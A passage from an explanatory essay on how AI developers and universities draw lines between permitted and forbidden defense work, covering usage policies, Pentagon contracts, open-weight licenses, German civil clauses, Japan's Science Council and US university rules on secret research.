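# How AI labs and universities draw lines between permitted and forbidden defense work

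## What counts as defense work, and where the rules are written

AI companies and universities publish rules on which military and intelligence work they will do, sell or allow. Defense work means research, products or services made for or used by armed forces, defense ministries or intelligence agencies. It includes spare-parts planning as well as weapons. A few of the rules forbid all defense work. Most allow some but forbid, for instance, weapons, secret research or spying on a country's own residents.

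Universities wrote rules of this kind decades before chatbots existed. The companies' rules began to matter once armies found uses for large language models. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI developers: Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google (Gemini), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and xAI (Grok), which now belongs to SpaceX. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), which draws on contract papers the outlet sued to obtain, reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from "warfighting" to logistics. In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic publicly disputed limits that Anthropic wanted in its contract.

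### The range of defense work

Much of this work is ordinary office work. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, cites a person familiar with uses at OpenAI, who said the vast majority of military work is unclassified and consists of routine documents in personnel, logistics and contracting. Someone close to a supplier has a reason to emphasize routine uses, but the claim is plausible because the Pentagon's own AI platform has 1.7 million users, and few of them can be selecting targets.

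In logistics, the U.S. Air Force uses software called the Predictive Analytics and Decision Assistant (PANDA). The U.S. Air Force's *PANDA* page describes algorithms that use aircraft sensor data to detect parts that are wearing out, so mechanics can replace them before they fail. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the Air Force already uses similar software on older engines, including those in the T-38 trainer and the C-130 transport.

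Translation and intelligence analysis are closer to operations. On a Pacific deployment, US Marines used generative AI to work through thousands of publicly available articles, reports, images and videos. One officer, Captain Kristin Enzenauer, used language models to translate and summarize foreign news, according to an account on OODA Loop. Enzenauer also told DefenseScoop that a tool from the company Vannevar Labs picked out every mention of the unit in foreign media.

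Cyber operations include both defending computer networks and breaking into them. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) lists cyber-defense partnerships with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, France, Germany, Poland and the Netherlands. *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, predicts that militaries will adopt AI agents for offensive cyber operations over the next few years.

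The best-known case of target identification is the Maven Smart System, whose lead contractor is the US data-analytics company Palantir. Maven searches satellite pictures, drone and sensor feeds, social media and data from commercial brokers for people and objects of interest. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) cites reports that in the war with Iran the Pentagon used AI to generate hundreds of target recommendations, rank them and assess whether an attack would be legal. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes an Army demonstration in which 20 people with Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. But the Brennan Center also cites a report that in 2024 Maven's algorithms correctly identified a tank about 60 percent of the time in good weather and 30 percent in snow. The software has changed a good deal since then.

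In weapons control, software steers or fires the weapon. In *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026), Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, explained how a cheap drone can guide itself using a camera pointed at the ground. Allen thought such a drone was probably less reliable than a Tomahawk cruise missile, which costs millions of dollars a shot, but it sells for a fraction of the price. US officials cited by Lee say the Army has sent almost 10,000 of these AI-guided drones to the region during the Iran war.

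Basic research is the furthest removed from all this. In the late 1950s the US Office of Naval Research paid for Frank Rosenblatt's work on the perceptron, an early machine that learned to sort simple images. Neural networks that grew out of that work are now used in chatbots, photo albums and drones.

### Dual use

The perceptron is a case of dual use, meaning that it serves both civilian and military purposes. Aircraft maintenance software is a plainer example. In *USAF adopts predictive maintenance AI tools to speed sustainment efforts* (McDonald, 2026), John Sneden, who oversees engine programs for the Air Force, says the service typically has predictive tools for its commercial-style engines, because commercial operators already use them. A developer who refused to make "military" maintenance software would therefore have to withhold the tool from airlines too, or accept that the Air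 Force will benefit. Predictive maintenance can also support combat, since the Air Force lists picking the most reliable aircraft for a mission among its benefits.

Large language models make the problem harder because they are what the Brennan Center calls foundation models, which developers train on massive datasets for general tasks. The user supplies the purpose, often in a single sentence. Allen's account to Lee shows how little separates harmless uses from lethal ones. Around 2019, software could detect 20 people in a drone photograph. Current models can add that none of the 20 were there the day before and that they have weapons near them, which is almost a first draft of an intelligence report. A model can then list which aircraft or artillery are within range and recommend one for the strike. An analyst might go through all of these stages in one sitting with one product.

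Some kinds of defense work are easy to rule out. Fire-control software, which aims and releases weapons, has few civilian buyers, so a company can refuse to write it without hurting anyone else. For work that is less clearly military, the technology alone doesn't separate permitted cases from forbidden ones, so rule-makers have to consider something else, such as who the customer is, what the customer wants the work for, or how much a person still decides.

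### Where the rules are written

A usage policy, also called an acceptable-use policy, is a company's published list of what customers may not do with its models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers individuals, software developers, customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider, and end users, meaning the people or organizations that use a system even if someone else bought it. Anthropic forbids all of them to develop weapons or to build software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement". The company can change this list on its own, which lets it react quickly to a new danger but also lets it drop a promise without asking anyone. In its terms for Claude on Google's cloud, Anthropic (2024) made the policy part of the customer's contract and said it might update the policy.

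A contract negotiated with one customer can loosen or tighten the published policy. It binds only the parties who signed it, as Tillipman notes in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026). Normally both sides must agree to a change, but in US federal contracting the government can direct changes and end a contract at its own convenience. An agency that buys AI as ordinary commercial software does so on commercial terms, according to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). Press reports suggest that many of the recent military deals are instead "Other Transaction" agreements, which fall outside the main federal purchasing rulebook. Under those agreements, Tillipman writes, the parties negotiate both the guardrails and the procedure for settling disputes.

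Licenses govern open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's servers. Some developers attach a list of forbidden uses, as Meta did with its Llama models, while others use standard software licenses without one. A developer can change the terms for its next release, but people who already have a copy generally keep it under the terms they accepted.

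University research codes bind the institution's own staff. Some contain a civil clause (in German, *Zivilklausel*), a commitment to do research only for civilian or peaceful purposes. Others regulate secrecy in research but not its military purpose. A university's senate or governing board can usually amend the code, and a legislature can overrule either body.

Funders attach conditions to their grants. When the European Union set up its research program Horizon Europe in 2021, it required projects to focus exclusively on civil applications. A defense ministry may set other terms, such as the right to review papers before publication. Only the funder, or the lawmakers behind it, can change these terms. A researcher who dislikes them can try to negotiate or turn down the grant.

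Statutes and the armed forces' own directives apply to the military user regardless of the supplier's own rules, but they leave gaps. Rosen notes in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is internal policy and not law, and argues that companies have used their policies to set limits that governments had not.

### When the policy and the contract differ

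A company's published policy does not always show what its military customers may do. Anthropic may sign contracts with certain government customers that "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities" if it judges the safeguards adequate. Its public ban on targeting software therefore may not apply to a defense ministry using Claude. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that Claude, running inside Maven, generated proposed targets in the Iran campaign. Whether that broke any rule depends on agreements that outsiders have not seen in full.

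OpenAI's agreements with the Pentagon also differ from its public policy. The Decoder reported that the deal to join the Pentagon's unclassified platform in February 2026 lifted many of the company's usual restrictions. OpenAI says its later contract for classified work bars mass domestic surveillance, the directing of autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

Outsiders can do little to check such statements. In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the defense secretary asking for the full terms of eight companies' agreements. She complained that the Pentagon had disclosed almost nothing beyond the phrase "lawful operational use" (Warren, 2026). The Intercept's lawsuit produced more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. The government blacked out the whole "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's amended contract of February 27.

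Even when a line is unredacted, it can be unclear whether the final agreement included it. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a clause in one of the released documents that called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that the document was a draft and that it had rejected the wording. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI's account may well be right, but nobody outside the deal can verify it without the final text.

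### How a model reaches a military user

The simplest route is for the developer to sign directly with the Pentagon, so that it knows who its customer is. The Pentagon opened its platform, GenAI.mil, in December 2025 with a version of Gemini and announced the addition of ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August 2026.

A military user can also reach a model through a cloud provider, a company such as Google, Amazon or Microsoft that rents out computing power and offers other firms' models alongside its own. Intermediaries then have to pass on the developer's rules. Under Anthropic's 2024 terms for Google's cloud, a customer had to make "reasonable efforts" to see that its own customers and end users obeyed the usage policy, a weaker duty than guaranteeing compliance.

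When a developer works through a contractor, its model becomes one component of the contractor's product. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that Claude entered the Pentagon's classified systems as part of Palantir's Maven toolkit, and Rosen describes Palantir as the main channel through which Anthropic's models reach the British defense ministry. In 2024, Microsoft and Palantir similarly offered OpenAI's GPT-4 to US defense and intelligence agencies. Fortune (2024) observed that such partnerships can hide a developer's part in the work, because contract records name only the lead firm. They also split up the rights over the model. Tillipman explains that the agreement between developer and contractor may govern how soldiers use it, whatever the developer has agreed with the government directly.

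The last route is for an army to download an open-weight model onto its own machines. This requires no account, and the developer may never learn of it.

Many of the most sensitive uses take place on classified networks, which hold a government's secret information, are kept apart from the public internet, and are open only to people with a security clearance. The Pentagon grades its cloud systems by "Impact Level". GenAI.mil handles Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified material. Level 6 covers information classified up to secret, and Level 7 covers more tightly restricted information. In May 2026 the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced that eight companies would supply Levels 6 and 7: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Anthropic was not among them, and as of September the Pentagon planned to move all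 its classified work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

A developer cannot monitor a classified network from its own offices as it would an ordinary account. It needs cleared staff and the government's permission.

### Coherence and enforceability

Rules this different can still be judged by whether they are coherent and enforceable. A rule is coherent if it treats similar cases alike and the reason given for it applies to the cases it covers. It is enforceable if someone who can stop the work can also see the fact that determines whether the rule applies.

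A rule that is easy to enforce may not fit its purpose. Suppose a landlord bans guitars so that tenants can sleep. The landlord can easily spot a guitar case and end a lease, but the ban applies to a tenant who plays softly at noon and not to one who uses loudspeakers at two in the morning. Banning any noise that wakes a neighbor fits the purpose better, but the landlord lives in another town and can't hear the noise, and the neighbor who hears it can't evict anyone. This rule works only if the neighbor can report the noise to the landlord and be believed. On a classified network, secrecy law may forbid people who see a violation from reporting it to those who can enforce the rule.

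## Bans on all military work

The simplest rule on defense work is to refuse all of it. An institution with such a rule never has to decide which weapons are acceptable or how much a machine may do on its own, but it still has to decide what counts as military work. In practice, people look at who pays for a project, what its official purpose is, or how someone could foreseeably use the result. These criteria can conflict, as when a defense ministry pays for malaria research or a camera maker pays for a sensor that ends up in a missile.

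### The wording of German civil clauses

After 1945, the Allies ordered the first German civil clause for what is now the Technical University (TU) of Berlin. They did so because its department of military technology had worked for the Nazi war effort, according to *Civil Clause (Zivilklausel)* (2026), an explainer by the student union AStA Uni Paderborn. In 1986, the University of Bremen became the first to adopt one voluntarily, according to Böhm's *Zeitenwende an Bremer Hochschulen* (2026).

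*Liste aktueller Zivilklauseln sortiert nach dem Datum ihres Bestehens* (2018), by the campaign group Hochschulen für den Frieden, collects the texts. In the 1986 resolution, Bremen's Academic Senate, the university's elected assembly, rejected any part in research "with military use or objective". It also called on members to refuse topics and money that "can serve armament purposes". Read literally, "can" covers a great deal of engineering. In 2012 the Senate reaffirmed the principle, but members were now to discuss such topics publicly and reject them where appropriate.

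TU Berlin's 1991 resolution focused on funding and barred the university from accepting contracts or grants for research relevant to armaments. In doubtful cases, the applicant had to show that the research aim was "not primarily" military. If doubts remained, the university would not administer the funds or employ the staff they paid for. This is one of the easiest clauses to enforce, since a project without an account or employment contracts usually can't start. The university's Senate acknowledged that the clause departed from a provision of federal university law. It also conceded that it could not stop outsiders from misusing published results.

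Also in 1991, Dortmund's Senate ruled out projects "recognizably" meant to serve military purposes. It added a clause to its model research contract in which the client promises to use the results only for civilian purposes. The clause still applies after the project ends, but it binds only the client, not others who read the paper.

In its 2013 clause, Göttingen's Senate asked the university's leadership to ensure that researchers report projects with a recognizable military purpose, and to inform the Senate about them once a year. Researchers need to report a dual-use project only if they can foresee that someone intends to use the results militarily, not merely that someone could. Bremen had gone further in 1986 by asking researchers to refuse military work.

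Some clauses, such as Tübingen's from 2010, refer to "peaceful" purposes but don't mention civilian ones. This matters because most governments say their armies exist to keep the peace. The Technical University of Darmstadt's clause uses both words, but a reading published by the student union, AStA TU Darmstadt, still accepts that some military acts can serve peaceful aims, namely protection, supply, reconnaissance and direct defense. Under that reading, a drone that spots an approaching tank column might be allowed.

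### How many universities have a clause, and whether they obey it

According to AStA Uni Paderborn, 12 universities had a civil clause in 2009 and more than 70 have one today. *Kassels Studierende stellen sich gegen die Kriegsmaschine* (Kaya, 2026), an article in the left-wing magazine *Jacobin*, also gives a figure of over 70, including research institutions.

These numbers overstate how many universities have a ban. The 2018 list has 64 entries, and several contain no prohibition. Kiel is on it because of a Latin motto meaning that peace is the highest good, and Nordhausen because its statutes mention responsibility for peace alongside social justice and the environment. About 30 of the 64 are institutions in North Rhine-Westphalia that adopted their texts in 2015, the year after the state put a clause in its university law. Many were probably responding to the law more than to a local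 campaign. The state dropped its clause in 2019, which left the universities free to drop theirs.

Compliance is harder to measure. IMI (2021), a research institute that campaigns against militarization, complains that many contracts for military research escape public scrutiny because the parties treat them as confidential. A tally of defense-funded projects at universities with clauses would therefore miss an unknown number. Böhm writes that disputes at Bremen over cooperation with the arms industry kept recurring under the voluntary clause, so the state parliament wrote the clause into law in 2015. At the University of Kassel, nobody had the job of applying the clause. In Zivile Universität Kassel's *Für eine starke Zivilklausel an der Uni Kassel*, staff asked for an elected ethics commission whose decisions would bind the university. The next section discusses review committees of this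 type.

### Bavaria's law against civil clauses

Bavaria made such clauses illegal with a law of July 23, 2024, to support the German military, the Bundeswehr. The bill, as quoted in slides from ZaPF, a conference of physics students, prohibited any restriction of research to civilian uses and allowed Germany and its NATO allies to use research results for military purposes. Under the bill, universities "should" cooperate with the Bundeswehr, and would have to if the state ministry found, at the Bundeswehr's request, that national security required it.

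Bavaria's ban on civil clauses applied mostly to future clauses, because few, if any, already existed. Gössner (2025), a critic of the law, writes that no Bavarian university had ever had one, but the 2018 list includes one, at Erlangen-Nürnberg.

About 200 plaintiffs, including the education union GEW, challenged the law before the Bavarian Constitutional Court. The court struck down compulsory cooperation because only the federal parliament may legislate on national defense, and a state that does so also infringes academic freedom (*Pressemitteilung zur Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs vom 3. März 2026*, 2026). The general rule that universities should cooperate stands. GEW called the ruling an important partial success in *Verfassungsgericht stoppt Zwang zur Bundeswehr-Kooperation an Hochschulen* (2026).

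The court dismissed the challenge to the ban on civil clauses as inadmissible, so it did not decide whether a state may impose such a ban. The plaintiffs had argued that the ban took away a university's power to limit its own research, but only a holder of the right to academic self-government could raise that objection, and no university or faculty had joined the suit. The judges remarked that the ban favors the freedom of individual scientists, since under it a university cannot stop inventors from putting their own results to military use. AStA Uni Paderborn's summary, that the court ruled such bans permissible, therefore overstates the decision. A Bavarian university could still bring the case, but it may not want to, since Universität Bayern e. V., the association of the state's universities, had told the legislature that it supported a cooperative attitude toward the Bundeswehr.

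### Universities that weakened their clauses in 2026

By early 2025, according to Gössner, the conservative CDU and the liberal FDP were calling for the removal of civil clauses nationwide. In 2026 several universities began to weaken their clauses without a state forcing them to.

At Paderborn, the old civil clause said research was "exclusively committed to civilian and peaceful purposes". The university's leadership proposed saying instead that research "contributes to a peaceful and democratic society". On July 8 the Senate adopted a weaker version that it had received shortly before the vote. The Studierendenparlament der Universität Paderborn's *Stellungnahme Zivilklausel* (2026) called this a de facto abolition. The students also complained that the leadership had justified the change mainly by saying that civil clauses were unconstitutional, and that it had relied on an in-house employment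 lawyer for this claim without consulting a constitutional expert. In April, Universität Potsdam (2026) recorded in its Senate minutes that courts had ruled civil clauses unconstitutional, but it didn't name the judgments, and the Bavarian decision made no such ruling.

The University of Kassel was one of four universities in the state of Hesse with a civil clause in July, according to ntv's *Diese Hochschulen in Hessen halten an Zivilklausel fest* (2026). The clause, printed in Universität Kassel (2024), committed research exclusively to peaceful aims and directed it, "especially the development and optimization of technical systems", toward civilian use. The draft replacement removed the explicit reference to civilian purposes. In a student referendum, 82 percent voted to keep the old clause, according to *Zivilklausel Uni Kassel* (2026), a press release from the staff initiative Zivile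 Uni Kassel. GEW Hessen, the state branch of the education union, reports that the initiative had collected 876 signatures and that critics objected to the professors' absolute majority in the Senate. Students occupied a lecture hall, which police cleared. The Senate voted for the change on November 4, according to dpa-AFX's *Uni Kassel ändert Zivilklausel* (2026).

The most recent dispute is over Bremen's clause, the oldest voluntary one. On December 3 the CDU and FDP in Bremen announced that they wanted to abolish it and would go to court over it. Böhm reports that Henrike Müller, the Green politician who had proposed writing the clause into law and who now runs the state's science ministry, also wants to get rid of it.

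### Japan's Science Council and the defense ministry's fund

Japan developed a similar norm without writing it into law or, in most cases, university statutes. The Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, declared in 1950 that they would never do research for war. It repeated the pledge in 1967, this time against research for "military purposes", after it emerged that the US Army had helped pay for an international physics conference in Japan.

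The council returned to the question in March 2017 because the defense ministry had begun to pay universities for research. The ministry's program, the Innovative Science and Technology Initiative for Security, started in 2015 with about 300 million yen and had around 11 billion yen by 2017. It funds basic research on technology with civilian uses that may later help defense, and the ministry says grantees may publish freely. In its 2017 Statement on Research for Military Security, the council reaffirmed both earlier pledges. It objected that ministry officials manage the projects' progress, which it saw as too much government intervention in research. It also said that universities should examine the source of funds before work begins, because scientists cannot control what others later do with their results. The council asked each university to set up its own review.

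Many universities responded by refusing to apply or by requiring approval first. Hokkaido University, which already had a grant to study how tiny bubbles can reduce drag on a ship's hull, withdrew from the program in 2018. Applications from universities fell from 58 in 2015 to 23 in 2016, 22 in 2017 and 12 in 2018. The statement can't have caused the steepest drop, which came before it, but the public argument that led to the statement may have. Applications later recovered and passed 100 in 2025.

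By then the council had softened its tone. Its president, the physicist Takaaki Kajita, wrote to the government in 2022 that it was difficult to sort research simply into dual-use and other kinds. The council insisted that the letter did not revoke the 2017 statement. A law passed in June 2025 changes the council from a government body into a separate corporation from October 2026. It followed a long dispute that began when the prime minister refused to appoint six of the council's nominees. The law does not repeal the council's pledges, which were never legally binding. Japanese universities can apply for the defense ministry's money, or cite the council's statements as a reason not to.

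### OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare"

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses of its models. The phrase appeared in a list of activities with a high risk of physical harm, next to a separate entry for weapons development. OpenAI removed the phrase when it rewrote the policy on January 10, and The Intercept reported the change two days later. The new policy prohibited using the service to harm oneself or others, and gave developing or using weapons as one example.

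One reason OpenAI gave The Intercept for changing its policy was that it wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply. This isn't very persuasive, because a ban on military use is already easy to remember. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who specializes in AI safety, told the outlet that the old text clearly disallowed military use, while the new text left more flexibility.

OpenAI's other explanation was that some national security work fitted its mission. It was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to find security holes in open-source software, and said it was unclear whether the old policy allowed this. The concern was reasonable, because hospitals and power companies also run open-source software, and a literal reading of the ban would have stopped OpenAI from helping to repair it because a military agency had organized the effort. But this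 argument justifies an exception for defensive cybersecurity, and doesn't explain why OpenAI also stopped forbidding work such as planning an army's supply routes in wartime.

The ban had also been narrower in practice than it looked. In October 2023, with the policy still in force, Microsoft suggested in a presentation to the US military that it could use OpenAI's image generator to help train battlefield software, The Intercept later reported. Microsoft called this a pitch for possible uses and said the work had not begun. OpenAI said it had no part in the presentation. Microsoft sold OpenAI's models through its own cloud and under its own terms, so OpenAI's ban did not necessarily apply to customers who bought them there.

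### DeepSeek's license

The Chinese developer DeepSeek put an even broader ban in the October 2023 license for its early open-weight models. The license prohibits using the models or anything derived from them "for military use in any way". It covered DeepSeek Coder, DeepSeek-V2 and the first release of DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024.

DeepSeek's newer models don't carry the term. In January 2025 the company released its reasoning model R1 under the MIT license, a short standard software license that allows any use as long as the copyright notice stays attached. It used the same license for the updated V3 in March 2025 and for V3.1 and V3.2 later that year. DeepSeek promoted the new terms as letting anyone build on its models and sell the results. Some smaller versions of R1 remain subject to Meta's license because DeepSeek made them by further training Meta's Llama models. That license has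 its own military ban, with exceptions for certain governments.

An army can therefore follow the rules by downloading a later model, or break them by running the older ones unnoticed. The section on enforcement covers undetected use.

### Arguments for a total ban

A total ban is attractive in practice because it is easy to apply. A grants officer doesn't need to know international law or guess whether the next war will be just. The ban works well when the officer checks something visible, such as the funder's name, but less well when it depends on the purpose of the work, because the applicant, who wants the funding, writes the description of that purpose.

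Supporters also argue that military money changes what universities study. GEW Hessen warns that growing dependence on outside funding lets political and economic interests steer research and teaching. The Science Council of Japan has a similar but more specific complaint, that ministry officials manage projects. This worry is a reason for rules on who pays and on what terms, but not for forbidding a scientist from studying the same question with civilian money.

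The argument from complicity is that people who knowingly help to build a weapon share responsibility for what it does. Paderborn's student parliament argued that a university with many international students may become partly responsible for deaths among people close to those students. The argument is strongest for work with a definite military purpose and weakens as more steps separate the research from the weapon. Almost nobody would hold the inventor of the ball bearing responsible for tanks. The argument also assumes that the military use is wrong. A researcher who helps to shoot down missiles aimed at Kyiv apartment blocks may be proud of that work, and many Europeans have come to doubt the assumption since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

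Supporters have a partial reply to the charge that they leave the country defenseless. They argued in a 2019 statement, which the Paderborn students reissued in 2026, that a civil clause bars military research only from civilian institutions. The state can still fund such research in its own laboratories or in industry.

### Arguments against a total ban

The legal objection in Germany rests on Article 5 of the constitution, which protects academic freedom. Stephan Theobald, a hydraulic engineer who chairs Kassel's Senate but was speaking for himself, made this objection in Universität Kassel's podcast episode *Zivilklausel*. He said people had read the old clause as a prohibition, but a university's statutes can only appeal to researchers, not forbid them a topic. The same freedom would protect Theobald's own work if a future minister wanted to stop research on climate change. Zivilklausel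 Uni Köln's *Richtigstellung zur Einführung einer Zivilklausel* replies that a university exercises academic freedom when it democratically decides its own direction, because no state is interfering. Both sides have a reasonable claim, but one concerns the freedom of individual researchers and the other the freedom of the university, which is little help to a professor outvoted in the Senate.

The clause restricts that professor less if the university only refuses to host a contract than if it forbids the topic, though the difference may be small for research that needs an expensive laboratory. In a resolution, HRK (2026), the German Rectors' Conference affirmed the right of each university to hold these discussions independently. This doesn't settle the dispute over individual freedom, but it does protect institutions' freedom to choose. Bavaria's ban on civil clauses is hard to reconcile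 with that position.

Wolfgang Fackler of the governing CSU argued from national defense in a Bayerischer Landtag debate on the Bavarian law: "Without security there is no freedom." acatech, Germany's national academy of science and engineering, makes an economic argument. It finds that security research is cut off from the rest of the country's innovation system, so Germany misses possible gains in AI, space technology, sensors and cybersecurity. Civil clauses may contribute to this, but acatech also describes military innovation as concentrated in a few specialized organizations, which could persist without any clauses. According to a passage quoted in the working paper *Militarisierung der Forschung*, acatech's presidents recommended in 2022 that universities reconsider their civil clauses and that research on military technology come with accompanying research.

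### When one result serves both uses

Kassel's reformers and OpenAI both relied on the dual-use objection. Theobald gives the example of a thermal camera mounted on a drone, which can find people lost in a forest or soldiers to attack. Theobald calls the camera neither civilian nor military, because everything depends on how people use it later. Stefan Stache, a union representative in the same Senate, answered in Zivile Uni Kassel's press release that dual use is nothing new and that one can still distinguish between the purposes of research.

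They are partly talking about different things. Stache is right that a team developing a camera for mountain rescue has a different purpose from one developing an identical camera for an infantry division. A ban based on purpose therefore still makes sense for dual-use technology if the aim is to keep the university from working for the military. It would not keep the camera from the army, which could buy the mountain rescuers' version.

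Whether the Hokkaido project is allowed depends on the test, because reducing drag saves fuel on both container ships and destroyers. A rule about the funder forbids the work when the defense ministry pays and allows it when a shipping company does. That makes sense as a way to keep the ministry from directing university research, though it would be arbitrary as a way to prevent military use. Under a rule about purpose, the researchers could honestly say that they wanted to save fuel, and a committee would have trouble proving otherwise. A rule about foreseeable use could forbid the work if read literally, since anyone can foresee that a navy would like a faster ship. Göttingen's version requires a foreseeable intention to use the results militarily, which avoids banning a large share of engineering but mainly covers projects in which someone has already talked to the military.

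Users decide what a general-purpose language model is used for, so a ban like OpenAI's old one has to apply either to military users or to military activities. A ban on military users excludes an army dentist who wants help with a letter to a patient. If the ban covers activities instead, the company must decide which of an army's activities count as military, which removes the simplicity that made a total ban attractive.

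## University rules on secret research and case-by-case review

Many universities accept military work but set limits on it. Some reject a project only if the researchers may not publish their results, no matter who funds it. Others have a committee review doubtful projects one at a time.

### The wording of openness rules

Stanford University's *Openness in Research*, which the faculty senate adopted in April 1969 and last amended in 2016, forbids any research program that requires secrecy. Under the policy, a program requires secrecy if the university cannot publish some part of the documents that set it up, if a sponsor is likely to hold back results for more than 90 days, or if the work depends on confidential data so central that a group member without access could not fully take part.

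Sponsors can use the 90 days to file a patent or check that a paper doesn't reveal confidential information they supplied. The dean of research can approve a longer delay, but no student may join a project if the delay could hold up a thesis. Stanford also refuses contracts that would require it to hide the sponsor's name, with exceptions for some private donors. These terms apply to both commercial and military sponsors.

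The rule allows limited use of national security information. A researcher may consult controlled data if colleagues who can't see it can still do all the intellectually significant work in the project. Stanford University's *Export Controls and Stanford's Openness in Research Policy* applies the same test to foreign members of a research group. An engineer could therefore look up one component in a restricted data sheet, but could not build the project around that sheet if a Chinese doctoral student had to be excluded from every discussion of it.

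Stanford University's *Openness in Research Checklist* says reviewers should look for secrecy in calls for proposals, award notices and non-disclosure agreements. Stanford is well placed to enforce its limits on secrecy because reviewers can read the offending clause before anyone signs, without having to predict how the military might use the results.

MIT's rule is more flexible as written. *In the Public Interest* (Chan, Friedman and colleagues, 2002), a report by an MIT faculty committee, quotes the wording in force at the time. The provost, the university's chief academic officer, had to approve in advance any campus project that required secrecy about its methods, funding or results, or any other limit on publication or access. The provost had approved none since 1975. The committee recommended that MIT do no classified research on campus and that no student need a security clearance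 for a thesis. MIT's *Research Policy and Research Support* still allows restrictions in "rare instances".

Public universities' policies vary more. The University System of New Hampshire's *Classified Work* lets researchers join projects that use classified information if they use and store it off campus, but related work on campus must stay open. A 1971 version of the University of Minnesota's policy, quoted in the Center for Regulatory Effectiveness' *Academic and Research Institutions*, refused contracts that let a sponsor classify results retroactively, unless a university review found compelling reasons to accept them. By contrast, Colorado State University's *Classified Research* commits the university to following the federal security manual for classified work, and Arizona State University tries to keep classified projects from interfering with teaching and open research.

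### Fundamental research and the 1985 directive

US universities also have a legal reason to keep research open. Export controls limit the transfer of certain technologies to foreigners, and a professor can make such a transfer inside an American laboratory by explaining a device to a foreign student. Most university research is exempt from these controls because it counts as "fundamental research".

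The category of fundamental research comes from National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, which President Reagan issued in September 1985. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. It distinguishes this from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production. The word "fundamental" is misleading, because applied research can qualify, and so can research funded by the military. A Navy-funded study of how water flows around a hull is fundamental if the researchers may publish it, whereas a cancer study that a company keeps to itself is proprietary.

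The directive followed several years of argument. As relations with the Soviet Union worsened in the late 1970s, the US government began using export law to keep foreigners out of some scientific meetings and stop some papers. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, concluded that the Soviet Union was acquiring a lot of American technology but very little of it through universities. Two years later the Pentagon proposed contract terms that would have let its reviewers restrict unclassified findings. Chan and colleagues recount that the presidents of MIT, Caltech and Stanford told the White House their universities would refuse research on those terms.

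NSDD-189 largely gave the universities what they wanted. If a federal agency needs to control the results of fundamental research, it must classify them, and it should decide whether to do so before awarding the grant. The agency may not restrict unclassified work, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

The directive's exception for restrictions set by statute is a large one because it covers export controls. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* argued soon after the directive was issued that it and its cover memorandum contained a loophole through which the administration was trying to regain control. After the September 2001 attacks, some agencies asked universities to limit access to "sensitive" information that nobody had classified. The MIT committee advised refusing, partly because it could find no consistent definition of "sensitive". The directive has nonetheless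 lasted, and a 2008 Pentagon memo to the armed services, *Contracted Fundamental Research*, cites it as its first reference.

A university that gives a sponsor a veto over publication can lose the exemption for that project. The university may then need a license before a foreign student can work on the project. Even administrators who don't object to secrecy therefore have a practical reason to remove the veto clause.

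### The laboratories that take secret work

MIT began doing secret work off campus before the Vietnam War. During the Second World War, it ran the Radiation Laboratory, a secret radar project that grew to nearly 4,000 staff. In the early 1950s, MIT agreed to run a new air-defense laboratory for the armed forces. Its president, James Killian, did not think classified research belonged on the Cambridge campus, which was also short of space, so Lincoln Laboratory was built beside an airfield in Bedford, Massachusetts. The laboratory developed SAGE, a network that linked radars and anti-aircraft weapons to digital computers.

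MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory, which designed guidance systems for ballistic missiles, did secret work and employed a "thesis declassification officer" until the late 1960s. Time's *Universities*, written during the protests, reported that the Pentagon had spent $17 million on campus research the previous year. People generally considered this money "clean" because the work was not secret. But most of the Pentagon's money went to the two special laboratories, and MIT's administrators had almost no control over which projects the laboratories chose.

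On March 4, 1969, MIT faculty and students organized a research stoppage to protest the military use of science. MIT appointed a panel, which recommended more civilian projects and less secrecy at the university's laboratories. MIT's governing board went further and barred new work on systems meant for operational use as weapons. In May 1970 the university's president, Howard Johnson, announced that MIT could go on managing Lincoln Laboratory but could not keep the Instrumentation Laboratory under that restriction. The Instrumentation Laboratory became independent in 1973 as the Draper Laboratory. The protesters had got MIT out of missile guidance, but largely the same staff continued the work at Draper, which went on to design guidance for the Trident missile.

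In April 1969, Stanford students spent nine days occupying the Applied Electronics Laboratory, which did secret research for the military. The faculty senate passed its openness rule the following week. In 1970 Stanford cut its ties with the Stanford Research Institute, a contract-research organization that worked for the Pentagon.

Johns Hopkins University kept its Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), founded in 1942 to develop a fuze that detonates a shell near its target. APL has its own campus in Laurel, Maryland. It does classified work for the Pentagon and builds spacecraft for NASA. A university with such a laboratory can keep classified work out of its classrooms and remain a major defense contractor.

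### What harm an openness rule prevents

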